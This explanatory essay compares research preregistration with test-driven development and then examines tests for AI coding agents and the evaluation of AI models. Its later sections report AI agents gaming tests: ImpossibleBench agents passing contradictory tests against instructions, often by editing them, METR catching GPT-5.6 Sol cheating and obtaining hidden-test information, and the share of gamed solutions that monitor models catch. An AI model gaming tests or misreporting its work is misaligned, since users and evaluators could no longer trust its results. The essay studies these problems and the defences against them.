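Some parapsychologists think the effect is real and depends on who runs the experiment. Psi Encyclopedia's *UK Experimental Parapsychology* describes experimenters with strong paranormal beliefs who obtained highly significant results, and treats this as clear evidence that belief helps psychic abilities appear. The psychologist James Alcock, in *Parapsychology: Science of the anomalous or search for the soul?*, objects that principles like this explain away failures and help make the claim unfalsifiable. Believers might also be less careful experimenters, which would produce the same pattern.

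A weak but real effect could produce a 16% success rate, because small studies would usually miss it. But it would not easily explain why the rate is so much lower among researchers who commit to a plan. Larger studies would not settle the matter, because they would also be more likely to detect a false effect caused by a design flaw. It would be better to remove the possible flaws one at a time and see whether the excess of successes remains.

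### How far to trust the comparisons

Researchers chose whether to register, so registered and unregistered studies may differ in care even if every hypothesis tested is false. Researchers who register may also be more likely to check the random number generator, in which case some of the gap between the two groups' results reflects better experiments.

In both papers, the researchers did the coding themselves, and in the 2019 study they did it blind. Wiseman and Watt do not mention blinding in 2026, and it would have been difficult, because they took the registered hypotheses from the registry entries and the unregistered ones from the published papers. If an unregistered study tested six hypotheses and its paper reported only the two that worked, it would count as two successes out of two, while a registered study with the same results would count as two out of six. This is real bias that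 the comparison is meant to detect, but the gap between registered and unregistered studies therefore measures selective reporting and p-hacking together. The two coders initially disagreed on about 15% of the papers, mostly about how many formal hypotheses there were.

Watt runs the registry, which Wiseman and Watt declare as a competing interest. Both papers describe all their analyses as exploratory, which is slightly awkward for research on the value of registering in advance. But flexible analysis is unlikely to have created gaps of 20 and 30 percentage points from simple counts, and the 2026 data are public, so a sceptic can recount them.

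### Whether a registry needs reviewers

Wiseman and Watt contrast their result with the matched comparison by van den Akker and colleagues, which found no difference between ordinary psychology studies with and without a registered plan. The registered studies in that comparison used registries that nobody polices. Wiseman and Watt conclude that registries reduce questionable practices only when they involve a lot of scrutiny and transparency.

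Part of this is convincing. The questionnaire example shows how a reviewer can close a gap the researcher had not noticed, and almost every first submission had such a gap. This also fits the evidence from economics that detailed plans matter more than registration alone.

The word "only" is too strong. The Koestler registry combines review, permanent public entries and the posting of results, and we cannot tell from one registry which of these matters. Posting results may matter a good deal, because Wiseman and Watt counted results posted on the registry whether or not a journal had printed them, whereas van den Akker and colleagues had only published articles. Some of the difference between the two findings may therefore come from null results becoming visible rather than from changes in how researchers analysed their data.

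Clinical trials complicate the claim. Watt and Kennedy note that ClinicalTrials.gov also reviews entries for completeness and consistency, yet outcome switching remains common. Reviewing a plan when it is submitted does not ensure that anyone later compares it with the finished paper.

Wiseman and Watt accept that the large registries could not review everything, and suggest small registries run by specialists in each area. The Koestler registry took in fewer than eight studies a year (98 in 13 years), a tiny fraction of what the Open Science Framework receives. An easier first step would be to compare the Koestler studies with parapsychology studies registered on a self-service site. If review is what matters, the self-service studies should succeed nearly as often as the unregistered ones.

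## Test-driven development by human programmers

In test-first development, the criterion is a short test that the programmer writes a few minutes before the code it will check. The computer runs the test, and the programmer needs no registry or reviewers.

In each round of Kent Beck's method, the programmer watches a new test fail, writes just enough code to pass it, and tidies the code without changing what it does. Programmers call these steps red, green and refactor, because testing tools show failing tests in red and passing tests in green. The usual advice is to finish a round in about five minutes and never take more than ten, according to *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues, 2016).

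Watching the test fail matters because a test that passes before the code exists isn't checking anything. A test can also fail for the wrong reason, such as a typo in the test. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) points out that writing a test early does not prove that anyone saw the relevant failure.

### Splitting a restaurant bill

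Suppose a programmer has to write a function (a small reusable piece of code) that takes a restaurant bill and the number of diners and works out what each person pays. The only instruction is to split the bill equally.

| Round | New test | Why it fails at first | Code that passes all the tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 among 3 people gives $10, $10, $10 | The function doesn't exist | Return $10 three times, whatever the bill |
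| 2 | $40 among 2 people gives $20, $20 | The function returns $10, $10, $10 | Divide the bill by the number of people, rounding down to a whole cent |
| 3 | $10 among 3 people gives $3.34, $3.33, $3.33 | The function returns $3.33 three times | Divide as before, then add any leftover cents to the first person's share |

The code in round 1 looks absurd because it returns a fixed answer and ignores the bill. It is acceptable as a first step because it confirms that the test runs, and a fixed answer will fail the next test. A programmer who stopped after round 1 would be gaming the test. The programmer has to write the division to pass the test in round 2.

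In round 3, three diners split a ten-dollar bill, and "split the bill equally" leaves open who pays the odd cent. The restaurant could lose it, everyone could pay $3.34 and overpay by two cents in total, or one diner could cover it. The test needs an expected answer, so the programmer has to decide, or ask the restaurant, before she writes any code for this case. She then tidies up, perhaps by renaming a variable to make clear that the amounts are in cents, and reruns all three tests.

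The method settles only the ambiguities the programmer thinks of. With a bill of $10.01, this code would charge $3.35, $3.33 and $3.33, although $3.34, $3.34 and $3.33 would be fairer. The code still passes all three tests because none of them covers this case.

### Tests written afterwards, and tests for the customer

Programmers more often write the code first and the tests later. *Causal Factors, Benefits and Challenges of Test-Driven Development* (2021) explains that the tests then serve to verify finished features. A programmer who wrote the whole bill function before testing it might run it on $10, see $3.33 three times, and copy that into the test as the expected answer. The test would pass despite the missing cent, and it would fail if someone later corrected the function. This resembles HARKing, because the prediction comes from the result.

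Testing afterwards can mean two things, and much of the disagreement in the research depends on which is meant. In a waterfall process, programmers write the whole system and then test it. In iterative test-last development, they write one small feature, test it straight away, and move on to the next. The iterative version differs from TDD only in that programmers write the tests after the code in each short round.

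Acceptance tests check whether the finished software does what the customer needs, as Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*. For the restaurant, one might check that a table of seven can pay by card and that the payments add up to the bill. If the customer has agreed to the test in advance, the programmer cannot simply change it, which makes it closer to a registered plan than a TDD test is. A TDD test usually covers something much smaller, and the programmer who writes the code also writes the test.

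### The case studies at Microsoft and IBM

The most encouraging evidence comes from a study, published in 2008, of three teams at Microsoft and one at IBM that had adopted TDD. According to InfoQ's *TDD Improves Quality* (2009), the four products had 40% to 90% fewer defects per thousand lines of code before release than projects that did not use TDD. Managers estimated that TDD had added 15% to 35% to the initial development time, and the teams agreed that lower maintenance costs made up for it.

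These reductions may not be due to TDD, because nobody assigned teams to it at random and the comparison projects had different programmers and products. If TDD did cause them, it would be well worth the extra time. A product that would otherwise have had ten defects per thousand lines would have between one and six, and would take perhaps a quarter longer at the start. The estimate of extra time is the managers' impression, and the saving on maintenance is the teams' opinion.

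Other case studies also favour TDD. *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (Santos, Vegas and colleagues, 2020) reviews 36 earlier studies of TDD's effect on quality, of which 27 were case studies and only 8 were controlled experiments. Quality was higher with TDD in 28 of the 36. The results ranged from 39% worse to 267% better, although the studies measured quality in different ways, such as reported bugs or the share of tests passed.

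### Experiments that change the order

Erdogmus, Morisio and Torchiano (2005), in *On the Effectiveness of the Test-First Approach to Programming*, ran a controlled experiment with third-year students on a Java course in Turin. They grouped the students by skill, then randomly assigned them to write their tests first or last. Both groups built a program that keeps score in bowling, one small feature at a time, and wrote their own tests. The researchers judged the programs with 105 tests that the students never saw. Of the 35 students, 11 dropped out or did not hand in a final version, leaving 11 in the test-first group and 13 in the test-last group.

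The researchers had predicted that test-first students would write more tests, produce better programs and work faster. The test-first students did write more tests, 52% more per hour on average, or 28% more excluding two test-last students who wrote none. Quality was almost the same, with the test-last average 2% higher. The test-first group completed 28% more features per hour, but this difference was not statistically significant, even at the researchers' lenient 10% threshold. With three independent significance tests at that threshold and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is about 27%.

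Students who wrote more tests per hour also completed more features per hour. Erdogmus and colleagues concluded that test-first programming appears to raise productivity because it leads people to write more tests. This argument is weak because more capable students may do more of both. Both measures also divide by hours worked, which ranged from a few to 25. If two students write the same tests and features but one takes twice as long, the slower one scores half as much on both measures, so the measures will seem related even if the tests are useless. Erdogmus and colleagues said openly that they were revising their theory to fit the results, so this was not HARKing, but the revised theory still needs a new experiment.

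Rafique and Mišić (2013) conducted a meta-analysis of 27 studies. According to Fucci and colleagues, it found that TDD improved quality slightly over waterfall development, with a larger improvement in industry. In the academic studies that compared TDD with iterative test-last development, however, TDD did worse. TDD slightly reduced productivity compared with waterfall and slightly increased it compared with iterative test-last.

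Fucci and colleagues also summarise two reviews that conflict. In a 2010 review, TDD's benefit for quality shrank when the reviewers considered only the most rigorous studies. In a 2014 review, the benefit appeared only among studies that scored highly for both rigour and relevance. The reviews probably differ because the later reviewers gave credit for realistic industrial settings, where the favourable results come from.

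### Small steps matter more than order

Fucci and colleagues tried to find out which part of TDD accounts for its effects. In four five-day workshops at a Finnish security company and an Estonian online entertainment company, they taught 39 professional programmers both TDD and iterative test-last development. The programmers then completed up to three tasks each: controlling a vehicle on a grid, keeping score in bowling, and extending a program that recommends concerts. A plug-in in their programming software recorded each step, so the researchers could see how people had worked and not just which method they were supposed to use.

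The researchers measured the typical length of a round in each of 82 completed tasks, how much that length varied, the share of rounds in which the test came first, and the share spent on tidying the code. They then checked which of these measures correlated with program quality, again using hidden tests. Shorter and steadier rounds correlated with higher quality. A programmer with 50-minute rounds, the longest observed, could expect to score about 14 points lower out of 100 than one with average rounds of eight minutes. Cutting ten-minute rounds to five would add less than two points. Whether the test came first made so little difference that the researchers' procedure for simplifying the model dropped it.

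This does not prove that order is irrelevant. The correlation between writing tests first and quality was 0.12. With 82 observations, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.10 to 0.33, even before accounting for the same people doing several tasks. That range includes the correlation of about 0.27 between short rounds and quality. The four measures together left more than 85% of the variation in quality unexplained. The study also can't show that short rounds cause better programs, since good programmers may find it easier to work in small steps.

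More refactoring was associated with lower quality and lower productivity, an awkward result for test-driven development, which includes refactoring as a step. Fucci and colleagues suspect that many programmers added new, untested features while refactoring, and the plug-in could not distinguish the two.

Two earlier studies fit the emphasis on small steps. According to Fucci and colleagues, Pančur and Ciglarič (2011) ran two experiments that kept the rounds of the TDD and test-last groups about equally short, and found no evidence that it mattered whether tests came first or last. Müller and Höfer (2007) found that experts differed from novices mainly in how short and how regular their rounds were.

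### Twelve experiments with beginners

Santos and colleagues ran 12 experiments at eight universities and four companies, with 411 participants who had never used TDD or iterative test-last development. They taught participants both methods and gave them two and a half hours for each task, usually one about bowling and one about a vehicle. They measured quality as the percentage of the researchers' hidden tests that a program passed. Because they ran all the experiments themselves and reported them together, publication bias could not distort the overall result.

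Participants passed about 7 percentage points fewer tests with TDD than with iterative test-last development. The 95% confidence interval runs from 14 points fewer to slightly more, so the gap is not quite significant. The difference was significant in three of the 12 experiments, each time in favour of test-last.

| Average share of hidden tests passed | Iterative test-last | TDD |
|---|---|---|
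| Bowling task | 49% | 46% |
| Vehicle task | 29% | 25% |
| Students | 40% | 36% |
| Professionals | 50% | 38% |

The 7-point figure is probably too large. At one university, the test-last scores have exactly the same average (65.34%), median and spread as the bowling scores, and the TDD scores match the vehicle scores in the same way, so it seems that every student there did the bowling task test-last and the vehicle task with TDD. The vehicle task was about 20 points harder with either method, and this university had the largest drop, 28.6 points. A rough calculation that pools the other 11 experiments gives a gap of 4 to 5 points, with an interval from 11 points lower to 2 points higher with TDD. In the model that Santos and colleagues used to account for the task, the gap is 3 to 4 points.

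Professionals seemed to lose more from TDD than students did, about 10 points compared with 6. But only four companies took part, with 8 to 20 people each, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that on a small task, beginners do about as well whether they write tests before or after the code, and perhaps slightly worse with TDD.

### Why the case studies and experiments disagree

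Much of the reported benefit of TDD depends on what it was compared with. Of the 36 earlier studies, 29 compared TDD with a waterfall process and only 5 with iterative test-last development. Of the 4 iterative comparisons that gave a figure, 3 found a difference of 3% or less. In an experiment by George and Williams, professional pairs using TDD wrote programs of 18% higher quality but were 14% less productive, according to Erdogmus and colleagues. The other pairs left testing to the end, and most of them never did it, so the experiment largely compared testing with not testing. A company that switches from occasional testing to TDD also starts testing more, so its defects should fall even if writing the tests first makes no difference.

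The participants in the 12 experiments had only just learned TDD, whereas the teams in case studies had often used it for months or years. Santos and colleagues suggest that people may need that long before they benefit. They propose experiments with programmers who already know TDD well, to separate its effect from the effect of learning something new.

People who say they use TDD often don't. In the workshops that Fucci and colleagues ran, about three-quarters of the tasks were supposed to use TDD, but on average the test came first in only a third of the rounds. Some of the other rounds were for tidying code, so even someone who followed TDD perfectly would not have reached 100%. But the quarter of programmers who wrote tests first most often still did so in only about half of their rounds. The Turin experiment excluded students for ignoring the method only if they skipped tests for more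 than half of the features. An experiment in which many people ignore the method will underestimate its effect, whether good or bad.

Short tasks also leave out some benefits of tests, such as catching a mistake a year later when someone else changes the code. The tasks also came with detailed instructions. For bowling, the researchers had split the job into small pieces and specified each one, so the test-last group got much of the benefit of TDD without writing tests first. A programmer who starts with a vague instruction like "split the bill equally" has more to gain from choosing the expected answer first. Fucci and colleagues also say that writing tests first may help more when requirements are unclear or likely to change.

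The teams in case studies may also have been more committed. A team that adopts TDD may have a manager who cares about quality and may adopt other practices at the same time, such as pair programming, so it could have had fewer defects with any method. A company that tries TDD and gives it up also has less reason to publish a case study, so published cases may be unusually successful.

Both kinds of study can be right because they answer different questions. The experiments show what happens when beginners reverse the order of two steps for a few hours, while the case studies show what happened when a team changed how it worked over a long period. The most plausible reading is that most of the improvement in companies came from having many automated tests and working in small steps. TDD could still help by getting programmers to do both, because someone who must write the test first cannot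 run out of time before testing. The higher number of tests in the Turin experiment fits this, although that experiment was small.

### A criterion that guides the work

TDD and preregistration both put the criterion first, but for almost opposite reasons. A programmer writes a test first to guide the code, whereas a researcher registers a plan to prevent the data from influencing the analysis.

A programmer may change a test at any time. If the restaurant decides to absorb the odd cent, the programmer edits the expected answer, and nobody would call that misconduct. Software teams usually keep old versions of their files, so someone could look up what a test used to require, just as anyone can look up earlier versions of a trial's registry entry. But a changed test often just means that the programmer understands the problem better, so there is no reason to count such changes as failures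 the way psychologists count undisclosed deviations from registered plans.

Programmers also have less to lose than researchers. The typical round in the workshops lasted about four minutes, so a failed test set a programmer back a few minutes, whereas a null result can set a researcher back years. Each round begins with a failed test, so programmers have little to gain from hiding one.

This also means that a TDD test is weak evidence that the code is right. The same person usually writes both, so a misunderstanding can end up in both. If the restaurant had always wanted every diner to pay $3.34, the programmer's code would pass the test and both would be wrong. That is why the researchers in Turin and in the 12 later experiments judged programs with their own tests, which the participants could not see. In those 12 experiments, participants wrote tests whichever method they used, yet their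 programs passed at most half of the hidden tests on average, partly because the participants had little testing experience and little time.

Hidden tests are closer to a registered plan than the programmer's own tests are, because the person being evaluated cannot edit them or adapt the work to them. A programmer's own tests are enough for everyday work because she wants the code to work and would mainly be fooling herself by cheating. They are less reassuring if a contractor gets paid when the tests pass, or if an AI coding agent can edit the tests it has to satisfy.

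## Tests written first when an AI writes the code

A coding agent is a language model that can read a project's files, edit them and run programs, so it can write code and test it with little human help. The tests may come from the person who wants the code, from the project's existing files or from the agent itself.

A programmer's own test mainly guides her work. A test that a person gives to an agent is both an instruction, because the agent reads it to find out what the code should do, and a target, because the agent revises the code until the test passes. The person often accepts passing code without reading it, so the test also determines which code is accepted.

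An agent that sees the three tests for the function that splits a restaurant bill could write code that gives the right shares for only those three bills. An agent that can edit the tests could change the expected $3.34 to $3.33, so that the test passes with a cent still missing. If the agent wrote the tests itself, its misunderstandings may appear in both the tests and the code.

In a September 2026 survey of 87 papers and other records on tests in AI-assisted programming, Liang and colleagues recommend recording who chose a test's inputs, who decided the expected answers and what confirmed them. They relied on a single AI-assisted process to extract the data, and nobody independently repeated the screening, so the survey is more useful as an overview of the field than as a source of counts.

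### Asking an agent to write tests first

The simplest way to get an agent to write tests first is to ask it to. The results Liang and colleagues collected from such requests are small and mixed.

| Model and request | Tasks | Solved without the request | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, general test-first instructions | 14 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, test-first instructions for one Java framework | 10 | 8 | 7 |
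| Qwen3-Coder-30B, test-first guidance | 100 | 31 | 31 |

A difference of one task could easily be chance. In the largest comparison, asking the agent to write tests first did not change how many tasks it solved, but it broke 9.9% of the projects' existing tests, up from 6.1%. When the researchers also told the agent which existing tests its changes might affect, it broke only 1.8% of them, although it still broke something in about as many tasks.

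Tests also convey a rule less reliably than a sentence does. In another experiment that Liang and colleagues describe, researchers gave a model, Qwen3.6-27B, the same test inputs with two different sets of expected answers, each following its own rule, and then checked its code on new inputs. In the restaurant example, one set might give the odd cent to the first diner and the other to the last. The model always wrote correct code when the researchers stated the rule in words. When it had to work out the rule from the tests, it switched correctly between the rules in only 60.6% of the pairs (95% interval 43% to 77%).

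*TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from a system that makes the AI write tests first. The agent reads the project, writes tests for a missing function, writes the function and runs the tests. It can then revise the code, the tests or both, for up to ten rounds. The researchers tried it on 455 functions from eight Python projects and judged the results with the projects' own tests, which the agent never saw. They also ran four reduced versions, including one that wrote no tests and one that could not change its tests after writing them.

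| Functions completed correctly | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose coding agent | 61% | 84% | 53% |
| Best of the four reduced versions | 72% | 82% | 57% |
| Full TDD-Agent | 78% | 91% | 59% |

Freezing the agent's tests therefore lowered the score by at least 6 points with GPT-5-mini, 9 with DeepSeek and 2 with Qwen. The agent's first tests were only guesses about what the function should do, and some were wrong, so changing them could help even though preregistration depends on not changing the plan. The projects' own tests stayed fixed and out of the agent's reach, so it could not make success easier by editing its guesses.

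The order seems to matter much less than the repeated checking. Yu and colleagues also gave the models 224 short programming problems and asked for one answer to each, without running anything. Adding a request to the prompt for tests before the code raised the success rate by 1.7 points for GPT-5-mini, 0.6 for DeepSeek and 1.0 for Qwen. Fucci and colleagues found much the same with professional programmers, whose results depended more on working in short, steady rounds than on whether they wrote the tests or the code first.

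Most of TDD-Agent's remaining failures were functions that passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's. The agent had misunderstood the task and then written tests based on the same misunderstanding.

### Tests written after faulty code

Human programmers who write tests after the code may copy whatever the code returns into the test as the expected result. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often language models do something similar.

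The researchers had five models write ten solutions to each of a large set of Python problems, and kept only solutions that ran but gave wrong answers. They dropped the easy cases, which failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, and kept the hardest remaining fault for each problem. The same models then wrote tests, either from the problem description alone or with the faulty code in view. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct solution.

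Tests written from the description alone caught about 25% of the faults, while tests the model wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code caught about 14%. The gap appeared in all five models. Tests written from both the description and the code caught only about 2 percentage points more than tests written from the code alone. A likely reason for these results is that a language model bases what it writes on all the text before it, so a mistake in the code carries over into the tests' expected answers.

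Asking the models to reason step by step, summarise the code first or check their own tests did not close the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with self-checking and 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set caught fewer faults. Both sets ran more than 97% of the lines of code. The number of tests and the share of lines they run are therefore weak evidence that the tests are good.

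Even the better method missed three faults in four, partly because Konstantinou and colleagues kept only subtle faults that models had made while working from the same descriptions, and a model can misread a description twice. The problems were also short and the models were mostly small and cheap, so the percentages may not hold for the strongest agents.

### Whether agents' own tests help them

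In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 tasks. Each task is a real problem report from an open-source Python project. The agent sees the report and the project's code, and its fix counts as working if it passes hidden tests.

How often agents wrote new test files had little to do with their success. GPT-5.2 wrote them in 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Chen and colleagues then asked two models to write more tests and two to write none.

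| Model | Request | Solved before, of 500 | Solved after | Change in text the model read per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359 | 359 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371 | 366 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 317 | 304 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 300 | 291 | −33% |

None of the differences in solved tasks is statistically significant, while the savings for the last two models are large. Small losses are still possible, since the 95% interval for Kimi runs from 6.4 points worse to 1.2 points better. Each model also ran only once under each prompt, and the results vary a lot between runs. GPT-5.2 solved 27 tasks under the new prompt that it had failed under the old one, and failed 27 that it had solved.

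This is consistent with the TDD-Agent results, because most of these agents were not working test-first. On average, the first test file appeared about 40% of the way through a run. The files also contained far more statements that print a value than statements that check one. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, averaged about 20 prints and 5 checks per task. The agents mostly used tests to see what the program was doing, which can be useful but does not set a criterion.

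Agents' tests in real projects have a related weakness. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) analysed over 1.2 million changes that people and agents made to 2,168 software projects in 2025. It looked for mocks, which are stand-ins for real components, such as a pretend card reader that always approves the payment. Among changes that touched tests, 36% of those made by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. Mocks are often sensible because they avoid problems such as charging a real card every time a test runs. But a test with a mock can pass while the connection to the real card reader is broken. The comparison does not show that the agents' mocks were unnecessary, because agents and people may have worked on different kinds of code.

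### Passing without doing the job

Test gaming by agents is hard to measure in ordinary tasks because gamed and real solutions both pass the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by making tasks from two coding benchmarks impossible. They altered the tests to contradict the written description, for example by expecting the answer 3 where the description implies 2. They told the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed must have broken those instructions.

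GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench in which one expected answer was wrong, and 54% of those in which the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong expected answer, it passed only 2.9%. More capable models generally gamed the tests more, although the newer Claude models did so less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

These figures do not measure how often agents game ordinary tests, because the agents in this experiment had no honest way to pass. They also depend heavily on the instructions. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, passed more than 85% of the time when instructed to follow the description and pass all the tests. Those instructions conflict, so an agent that passed was at least obeying one of them. When the prompt included a rule for handling flawed tests, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and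 33% for o3. Such a rule helped less on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where it reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

### Three scores for one model

An evaluator that catches a model gaming a test has to decide how to score the attempt. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, faced this decision in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test set-up or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software.

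| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. Without METR's standard method, anyone could have picked a row after seeing the results, much as a replication team could have picked among 13 measures of success.

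METR did have a scoring rule, but it still says that none of the three numbers is a robust measurement. Marking a cheating attempt as a failure leaves open whether the model could have done the task honestly. Leaving these attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The 11.3 hours would also be too high if METR missed some of the cheating. Fixing a scoring rule in advance prevents researchers from picking a convenient one after seeing the results, but it can't show how the model would have done without cheating.

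METR published all three figures, so readers can see how much the result depends on the rule. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had the right to approve the post, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

### Tests that reject good code and accept bad code

The tests can be at fault as well as the agents. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified after auditing it. The benchmark was already a cleaned-up set of 500 problems, chosen from 1,699 after three experts had independently reviewed each one.

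OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%, about 82 problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced details that the description did not require. For example, one test required a function name that the description never mentioned, so correct fixes that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

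OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16% of the full 500, and the true share could be higher because some of the other 362 may have faults too.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. The problems and their fixes are public, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce parts of some problems or fixes word for word. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

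OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 to be broken, while teams of five engineers counted 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

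Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too lenient. The engineers found such tests in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI-assisted review found them in 4.1%. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound tasks and none of the broken ones would score 70%, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks.

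The faults all arise because the benchmark judges every possible fix with tests that developers wrote to check one particular fix. The developers had already made that fix, often after a long discussion that the agent cannot see. The criteria were therefore set before the agents' work, but after the solution they were based on.

Even code that passes a sound test may not be acceptable. In March, METR (2026) published a study in which, according to The Decoder, four developers who maintain three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. METR found that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the contributions that had passed the tests, even after adjusting for noise in their decisions. The adjustment matters because maintainers also reject good human-written code. LeadDev reports that METR mixed in human-written contributions known to be good, without telling the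 reviewers which were which, and the reviewers approved only 68% of them.

METR warns against reading this as a limit on what agents can do, since human contributors normally get comments and revise their work, which these agents could not do. The contributions came from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, so the share may differ for current ones. But a reader who took the benchmark score as the share of usable fixes would have overestimated that share by about a factor of two.

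### Hidden tests, locked tests, separate authors and human review

The most effective measure against gaming is to hide the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid them, the models' pass rate on the impossible tasks fell almost to zero. The models also did worse on the original, possible tasks, because they had lost a source of instructions. Hiding the tests also makes a faulty test more harmful. If a test requires a particular function name, an agent that cannot see the test cannot comply or object.

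Hidden tests do not always stay hidden. Models may have been trained on the answers, as they had been with SWE-bench Verified, and METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about a task's hidden tests during the evaluation. For the bill function, a sensible compromise would be to show the agent the three tests and keep a dozen other bills hidden for the final check.

Locking the tests, so that the agent can read but not change them, is gentler, and Zhong and colleagues found that it restored normal performance. How much gaming it prevents depends on the model. When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder gamed the self-contradictory tests, they edited the tests more than 79% of the time, so a lock blocks most of their gaming. GPT-5 and o3 more often passed without editing the tests. TDD-Agent's results suggest locking the tests that judge the work and leaving the agent free to correct the ones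 it writes for itself.

An agent that finds a faulty test also needs an honest way to respond. Zhong and colleagues let agents end the task by flagging it for a person. On the self-contradictory SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's gaming rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with only a small loss in performance on ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. This option resembles a registered report, where authors who find a problem with the plan take it to the editor instead of changing it themselves.

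The evidence for having someone else write the tests is more indirect. Konstantinou and colleagues showed that tests written in a fresh conversation, where the model cannot see the code, catch more faults. But the same model wrote both the code and the tests, and they did not compare this with tests from a different model or a person. Liang and colleagues caution that assigning one agent to program and another to test does not make them independent, since both may run on the same model or work from the same mistaken description. It is safest to have a person who knows what the restaurant wants write the expected answers.

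Human review catches problems that tests miss, as the maintainers' rejections suggest, but it is slow and imperfect. Three experts had approved each problem in SWE-bench Verified, including the 82 that later reviewers found faulty. It probably makes sense to have people check the tests before the work starts, because a few expected answers are quicker to check than the code that produces them, and one faulty test can lead to wrong verdicts on every solution that follows.

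Using a second model to look for gaming is cheaper. Zhong and colleagues found that such monitors caught 86% to 89% of gamed solutions to short problems, but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks, which are closer to real work.

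## Preregistering experiments on AI models

The tests in the previous section check code that a model has written. Researchers also run experiments on the models themselves, for example to find out whether a chatbot deceives its users or refuses dangerous requests. Much alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, takes this form. Researchers can choose among analyses as psychologists can, and they can repeat an experiment in minutes.

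### The held-out test set

Machine learning has long had its own criterion fixed in advance, the held-out test set. Developers usually divide their data into three parts. They train the model on the first, compare versions and adjust settings on the second, and judge the finished model on the third, the test set. A model can memorise its training data, so a high score on that data may mean little. The test score is a fair estimate of how the model will do on new data, provided nobody has used the test set to make decisions.

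Each further use weakens that estimate. Suppose 101 programs answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin. The best of them will probably score about 54%, because there were many tries. A researcher who sees all the scores could reverse the answers of every program that scored below 50%, then let all 101 vote on each question. The combined program will score about 60% on this test set but still 50% on new questions.

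Few researchers would do this deliberately, but a team that checks the test score after every change and keeps the changes that raise it is doing much the same thing more slowly. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites a 2015 paper on this problem, *The reusable holdout* by Dwork and colleagues, which deals with keeping conclusions valid when researchers choose each analysis based on earlier results.

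Vaccaro argues that experiments on model behaviour lack even the safeguard of held-out data, because the experiment is itself the evaluation. This is a little too strong, since a researcher could write 400 questions for a chatbot, refine the experiment on 200 of them and run the other 200 once. But readers would have to take her word that she had done this, whereas a dated public plan at least shows what she had decided beforehand.

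### Workshops and proposals

Henriques and colleagues ran a small trial of preregistration in computer vision in 2019. A workshop followed in December 2020 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The organisers complained that the field rewards papers for beating the best previous score, so researchers leave out negative results and other groups waste time repeating the same experiments. *The pre-registration workshop*, by Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, repeats this complaint. The workshops therefore reviewed papers before the authors ran their experiments, as journals do with registered reports.

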